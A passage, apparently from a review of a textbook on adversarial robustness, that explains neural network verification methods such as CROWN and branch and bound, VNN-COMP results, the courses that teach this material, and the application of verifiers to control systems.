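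On networks with 20 units per layer, Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than the exact verifier Reluplex, but its limits were a third to a half of the true values Reluplex found. Its limits were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, a slower way of combining similar line bounds. It could handle networks with more than 10,000 units in tens of seconds on one processor core.

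These experiments also show how far an estimate can be from a proven bound. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 units per layer, Fast-Lin proved that the minimum adversarial ℓ∞ distortion was at least 0.008 on average. CLEVER estimated it at 0.079, and the best attack needed 0.130. These results prove only that the true average lies between 0.008 and 0.130.

CROWN, introduced by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, allows the two lines to have different slopes. For a ReLU, any lower line with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. It also bounds curved functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, using tangents and straight lines between endpoints.

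CROWN's proved limits were 19% to 21% larger than Fast-Lin's on the four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin, though it was faster than exact methods and linear programming. On the CIFAR-10 network, its average ℓ∞ limit was 0.00169, compared with 0.00134 for Fast-Lin, but still less than half of one brightness step. Zhang and colleagues accepted Goodfellow's basic point, writing that CLEVER "is not a certified lower bound".

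### A worked example

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the book. A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. Its margin is

0.6 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂/2) − ReLU(x₁).

The simplest proof method tracks the range of each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 1.5, and the second's between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −0.4. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. It is too low because the method ignores that both units depend on x₁.

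Line bounds keep track of this. The first unit has a positive weight, so it gets a lower line with slope a. The second has a negative weight, so it gets its upper line, (x₁ + 1)/2. Then

margin ≥ 0.6 + a(x₁ + x₂/2) − (x₁ + 1)/2 = 0.1 + (a − 0.5)x₁ + (a/2)x₂.

The lowest value of this expression is 0.1 − |a − 0.5| − a/2. The result depends heavily on the slope:

| Method | Lower bound on the margin |
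|---|---|
| Separate ranges | −0.4 |
| Lines, a = 1 | −0.9 |
| Lines, a = 0 | −0.4 |
| Lines, a = 0.5 | −0.15 |
| Lines after splitting on the sign of x₁ | 0.1 |

CROWN's rule gives a = 1 here, the worst choice. Fast-Lin's formula happens to give the best one, 0.5, which makes x₁ cancel out. CROWN's rule did better on average in the experiments, but minimising the area at each unit doesn't always give the best bound for the whole network.

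α-CROWN, a later version, searches for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. It treats each slope as an adjustable number and uses gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without spoiling the proof. In the example it would move from a = 1 towards 0.5 and reach −0.15. No choice of a does better, so lines alone can't prove that this network is robust.

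Splitting the problem by the sign of x₁ solves it. If x₁ is negative or zero, the second unit outputs 0, and a lower line with slope 0 for the first unit shows that the margin is at least 0.6. If x₁ is positive, the second unit outputs exactly x₁. With a lower slope of 1 for the first unit, the margin is at least 0.6 + x₁ + x₂/2 − x₁ = 0.6 + x₂/2, which is never below 0.1. The margin equals 0.1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so 0.1 is the true minimum. The margin is positive in both cases, which proves robustness.

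Repeated splitting of this kind is called branch and bound. It makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because the network is linear in each case once every unit's sign is fixed. But the number of cases can double with each split, so modern verifiers discard a case as soon as its bound is positive and work on many cases in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once.

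β-CROWN makes line bounds work well with these splits. In the example, the split simply halves the range of x₁. A split on a unit deeper in the network instead adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, where z depends on many inputs. β-CROWN subtracts β·z from the lower bound, for some β of at least 0. Since z is not negative in this case, the result is still a valid lower bound. The method then adjusts β, like the slopes, to make the bound as high as possible.

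### How the book covers verification

Part 3 of Chen and Hsieh covers the ideas behind CROWN, although the book's contents list includes neither CROWN nor CLEVER, and Chapter 1 mentions CLEVER only as a robustness metric. After an overview in Chapter 7, Chapter 8 covers incomplete verifiers. It has a section on linear bound propagation, the family of methods that includes Fast-Lin and CROWN, and another on the dual form of the problem, which is another way to derive similar bounds. Chapter 9 covers complete verifiers, starting with mixed integer programming, which represents each ReLU's on-or-off state as a whole number, and ending with branch and bound using linear bounds, the approach of β-CROWN.

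Chapter 10 covers changes such as rotating an image or altering its colours. A rotation of a few degrees can change many pixel values by a large amount, and an ℓ∞ limit wide enough to include it would also allow changes that ruin the picture. Semantify-NN, which Chen co-developed, instead adds a layer in front of the network that takes the angle as its input and produces the rotated image. An ordinary verifier can then check a range of angles. Pixel values vary nonlinearly with the angle, so straight lines fit them poorly over a wide range. Dividing the range into short pieces gives tighter bounds, as a section of the chapter explains.

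Chapter 14 covers certified training, which uses verification to train the network. It computes the loss from proved lower bounds on the margins, not from attacked images. This loss is at least as high as the loss under any allowed perturbation, so reducing it also limits the worst case. A popular way to get the bounds is to compute a separate range for each unit, which is quick. These ranges are very loose for an ordinary network, but training on them favours weights that make them tighter. Such weights often make the network less accurate on unaltered images.

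### VNN-COMP and the size of networks

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each test case consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each set of cases gets 100.

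α,β-CROWN, which combines the methods above, has dominated the competition. Huan Zhang, a lead author of both the CLEVER and CROWN papers, heads the team behind it. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, reported its fourth win in a row, and it has won both competitions since.

In 2025 it scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600 in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4), according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, with no incorrect results. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The book's 2022 chapter on complete verifiers ends with this combination.

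The 2025 results also support Goodfellow's distinction between estimates and bounds. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and local search, gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the other six tools gave seven in total. Proofs can also be unreliable, because they usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware but not on another.

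α,β-CROWN came first again in July 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It includes α-CROWN-style slope optimisation and its own version of branch and bound. PyRAT was third. A deliberately simple tool that tries a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN came ninth out of 13. These older methods still beat several full verifiers, but they are no longer enough to compete with the best.

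The largest network in the 2026 competition is VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its size is a poor indicator of how much robustness a tool can prove, because some of its 18 test cases allow changes to only a single pixel. Other large networks in the competition have just two or five inputs. The tests on CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet are more typical of image classification and use networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

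Some of the properties are also very narrow. One set of cases checks whether an indoor object classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The two vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, compared with about 22 million for ViT-S/16, the small transformer from Chapter 1. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the verifiers have to prove robustness only to changes of one brightness step.

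## Tutorials and courses, 2018 to 2026

### From talks to a book

Chen taught much of this material in talks and tutorials for four years before the book came out. In October 2018 he gave a 40-minute talk at an AI conference in London and repeated it the next month as a guest lecture at MIT. *How CLEVER is your neural network?* (Chen, 2018) addressed neural network users worried about robustness and promised them an easily computed score for their own models.

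In his abstract, Chen overstated what CLEVER can do, writing that it estimates a "certified" lower bound below which no attack can succeed. Only a proved bound guarantees this, as Goodfellow had pointed out earlier that year. In the slides, Chen more carefully described CLEVER as a compromise between running known attacks and exact verification. He mainly suggested using it to score a model before and after a change, on the same data.

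Later tutorials were broader. Chen taught zeroth-order optimisation, the technique behind ZOO, at the data-mining conference KDD in 2019. In a tutorial for ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, Chen (2020) divided the subject into attack, defence and verification, which are also the book's three central parts. He put attack-independent scores such as CLEVER under verification. The CVPR tutorial of June 2021 was more practical. In *Our tutorial on Practical Adversarial Robustness at CVPR* (2021), Chen's co-presenter promised to survey attacks and defences and show how to use them, with code for the TensorFlow and Keras libraries.

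Others besides Chen taught the subject. *Adversarial Robustness*, a 2018 tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, emphasized verification and treated robustness as more than a security problem.

By the time of a summer school in Taipei in August 2021, Chen's outline was close to that of the book:

| Taipei outline, in order | Where the book covers it |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Part 1 |
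| Adversarial attack | Part 2 |
| Applications and extensions | Part 5, Chapters 19 and 20 |
| Model reprogramming | Part 5, Chapter 18 |
| Defence | Part 4 |
| Verification | Part 3 |

Chen's slides also covered smaller topics that the book includes: audio, text, graphs, reinforcement learning and image captioning each have a section in Chapter 6. The book presents its material in a different order, with verification before defence, so readers have already met proved bounds when they reach certified training in Chapter 14. It also has chapters on topics with no heading in the Taipei outline, such as decision trees and meta-learning, and separate sections for proofs in Chapters 3 and 18.

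Constructive uses, which were not among the three themes of 2020, later became a large part of the teaching. Model reprogramming opened the second half of the Taipei lectures, and in February 2022 Chen gave a tutorial called "Adversarial Machine Learning for Good" at AAAI, a general AI conference.

The slides for a panel discussion at the summer school, National Taiwan University's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024), include a flowchart by Chen to help researchers decide whether to publish a new defence. It summarises what the field had learned from the failure of early defences. If researchers have not tested the defence with a white-box PGD attack, the answer is "Don't publish". Later questions cover AutoAttack, hidden gradients, provable robustness, whether the defence outperforms randomised smoothing, and any loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

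### A free survey on the same themes

Readers who can't get the book can instead read a free survey by Chen and Sijia Liu. Chen and Liu posted it online in February 2022, six months before the book came out, and published it at AAAI in 2023. Its four themes of attack, defence, verification and novel applications correspond to Parts 2 to 5 of the book.

Chen and Liu meant it as a primer for a general audience and for AI researchers in other areas. They organised it around the life cycle of a model, from collecting data to deployment, whereas most earlier surveys examined one threat model in depth. The primer is much shorter than the book and covers only neural networks that classify inputs. It leaves out model stealing and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. It refers readers to a 2018 history of the field for models such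 as support vector machines. The book, by contrast, has a chapter on nearest-neighbour models and decision trees.

Two figures in the introduction need some caution. Chen and Liu cite a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 30% of cyberattacks by 2022 would involve poisoned data, model theft or adversarial examples. On one of his Taipei slides, Chen quotes the forecast as 30% of "all AI cyberattacks", a far smaller claim. Chen and Liu also cite a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations did not know how to secure their AI systems, but the sample is very small.

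### Courses that recommend the book

The clearest record of the book in teaching is Minhao Cheng's syllabus for *COMP 6211I Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a graduate seminar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Cheng, 2023). He requires no textbook but recommends two books, *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and Chen and Hsieh's.

The students mostly read papers. They handed in a one-page summary for each class, took turns presenting, and did a research project worth 35% of the grade. After four classes on machine-learning basics and an exam, the schedule has 18 classes on specific topics. Eight of them are about attacks, defences and verification, the core of Chen and Hsieh's book. Their readings include FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack, Madry's adversarial training, CROWN and randomised smoothing. The other ten cover privacy, stolen models, fairness, interpretability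 and uncertainty. The book touches on some of these, for example in its chapters on explanations and watermarking, but has no chapter on privacy or fairness. It would cover only about half of this course, although the publisher suggests it for courses on trustworthy machine learning.

Cheng now teaches a similar seminar at Penn State. The spring 2026 syllabus, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2026), again recommends the same two books, in the same words, without requiring either. It adds classes on generative models, watermarking, the security of language models, and unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The core readings on attacks, defences and verification have not changed since 2023.

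Cheng co-wrote at least three papers with both Chen and Hsieh, so he is not an independent adopter of the book. They include two on label-only attacks, one of which is on his reading list. No instructor without such ties appears to name the book in a public syllabus. This is only weak evidence that nobody else uses it, because many universities keep their reading lists behind a login.

### Courses that teach the research without the book

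Several courses cover the same research without using the book, and close colleagues of Chen and Hsieh teach some of them. Zhouxing Shi, who worked with both on the vision transformer study, taught the seminar *Robust and Verifiable AI* at the University of California, Riverside, in autumn 2025 and listed its textbook as "None". He lectured on adversarial robustness and on verification by integer programming and bound propagation, and students then presented papers on both topics.

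Huan Zhang, who led the work on CROWN with Chen and Hsieh as co-authors, uses a different textbook at the University of Illinois. His course, *Verification of Embedded and Cyberphysical systems* (Zhang, 2025), largely follows Sayan Mitra's *Verifying Cyberphysical Systems* and adds material on neural networks. In the spring 2024 timetable (University of Illinois, *Course Schedule*), one lecture introduces the verification problem for neural networks, and the next four cover integer and linear programming, bound propagation, branch and bound, and practical verifiers. Much of this parallels Chapters 7 to 9 of Chen and Hsieh, but the readings are the original papers, including those on CROWN and β-CROWN. Zhang assigned both papers again in 2025.

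Zhang also taught a more advanced course in autumn 2024, *Advanced Topics in Machine Learning and Formal Methods* (Zhang, 2024). It covered verification of neural networks and tree ensembles, and the use of language models in formal verification. Students had to read and summarise every assigned paper before class.

Instructors with no obvious link to Chen or Hsieh make similar choices. Everett's *Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), a course at Northeastern University, requires no textbook, and its sample schedule includes a lecture on CROWN and a class discussion of β-CROWN. National Taiwan University's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2025) also relies on papers, and Swarthmore College's autumn 2026 seminar on machine learning and security has no single required textbook.

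Some courses recommend other books. The course schedule for a robust machine-learning course at CISPA, a German research centre, lists three chapters of Kush Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* as extra reading for the first lecture. A course on neural network verification at the University of Virginia uses Aws Albarghouthi's book on that subject along with research papers. Both books are free online.

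### Why instructors might prefer papers

None of these instructors explains why they left the book out, though price may be one reason. The bookseller Schweitzer lists the e-book at €95.95, while Everett tells his students that all the papers are available online. But many students wouldn't have to pay for the book, because universities can subscribe to it through the publisher's ScienceDirect service. East Carolina University's library offers the full text to its authorised users. Price probably matters more to independent readers and to universities without a subscription.

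A lack of exercises may also put instructors off. Chen and Hsieh's table of contents lists no exercises, although 14 of the 21 chapters have a further reading section. The chapters could still contain some problems. Zhang sets three or four rounds of homework in each course, with programming and written proofs, and Everett sets three or four coding assignments. An instructor teaching from the book would probably have to write most such assignments.

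The pace of research explains part of the pattern, since no book from 2022 could cover the attacks on language models that fill much of Shi's timetable. But Cheng's core readings stayed the same for three years, and most of them date from before 2021, so a textbook could still cover that part of his course well.

The courses' format seems a better explanation. Cheng, Shi and Everett all want students to learn to read, present and criticise research papers. A textbook that summarises those papers is useful background but can't replace them. This would also explain why Cheng recommends the book without requiring it.

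No academic journal appears to have reviewed the book, and there is no reliable count of its citations. The TechTalks article of January 2023 is favourable, but it summarises the book without assessing its accuracy or comparing it with others. It also simplifies some of the methods. For example, it describes adversarial training as a second stage, in which engineers attack a finished model and then train it further on the results, whereas the standard method uses attacks throughout training.

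### Language models

Soon after the book came out, Chen's teaching shifted to foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In December 2022 he, Liu and Sayak Paul gave a NeurIPS tutorial on the robustness of these models. In 2023 he gave talks on planting backdoors in image generators, and by early 2024 most of his talks were about safety risks in language models and other generative AI.

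Chen's next textbook was *Introduction to Foundation Models*, which he wrote with Liu and Springer published in 2025. His list of books does not include a second edition of *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning*. His recent papers cover questions such as why a language model's safety training can fail after the model is fine-tuned on new data.

Shi's seminar shows the subject's shift towards generative models. Ten of its 24 student-led sessions are about the safety and security of language models and other generative models, including jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the model will read). Only six are about the book's central topics of attack, defence and verification in their general form. Shi still teaches the older ideas first, covering adversarial examples and bound propagation in the first two weeks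 and jailbreaking in the fifth.

### Control systems

Verification has also found a new audience among engineers who design controllers for robots, vehicles and power systems. Zhang's group presented α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed from CROWN, in a tutorial session at the 2026 American Control Conference. The group had 45 minutes, and three other teams, one of which included Everett, had 15 minutes each. The organisers promised demonstrations that participants could run and adapt to their own problems.

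The accompanying paper by Li and colleagues explains how a question about control becomes a question about bounds. Suppose a neural network controls a machine. Write x for the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and g(x) for its state one step later. To show that the machine settles at a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. They then have to prove that

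V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0 for every state x in a given region, except the target.

If V falls at every step, it acts like a measure of how far the machine still has to go. This condition has the same form as the robustness condition, with the drop in V replacing the margin, so α,β-CROWN can prove it in the same way.

In one of their code examples, the state consists of two numbers, each between −2 and 2. The program checks that

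V(g(x)) − 0.9 · V(x) < 0.000001,

so V has to fall by at least a tenth at each step, apart from a tiny tolerance. The tolerance is there because both terms are zero at the target, where V can't fall any further. Li and colleagues also use the software to bound where a system can be after one step, and to search for the cheapest sequence of control actions.

The method suits low-dimensional problems like this one, because a region with two inputs is far easier to split than one with the thousands of inputs in an image. The guarantee applies to the engineers' mathematical model of the machine, so it may not hold for the machine itself if the model is inaccurate.
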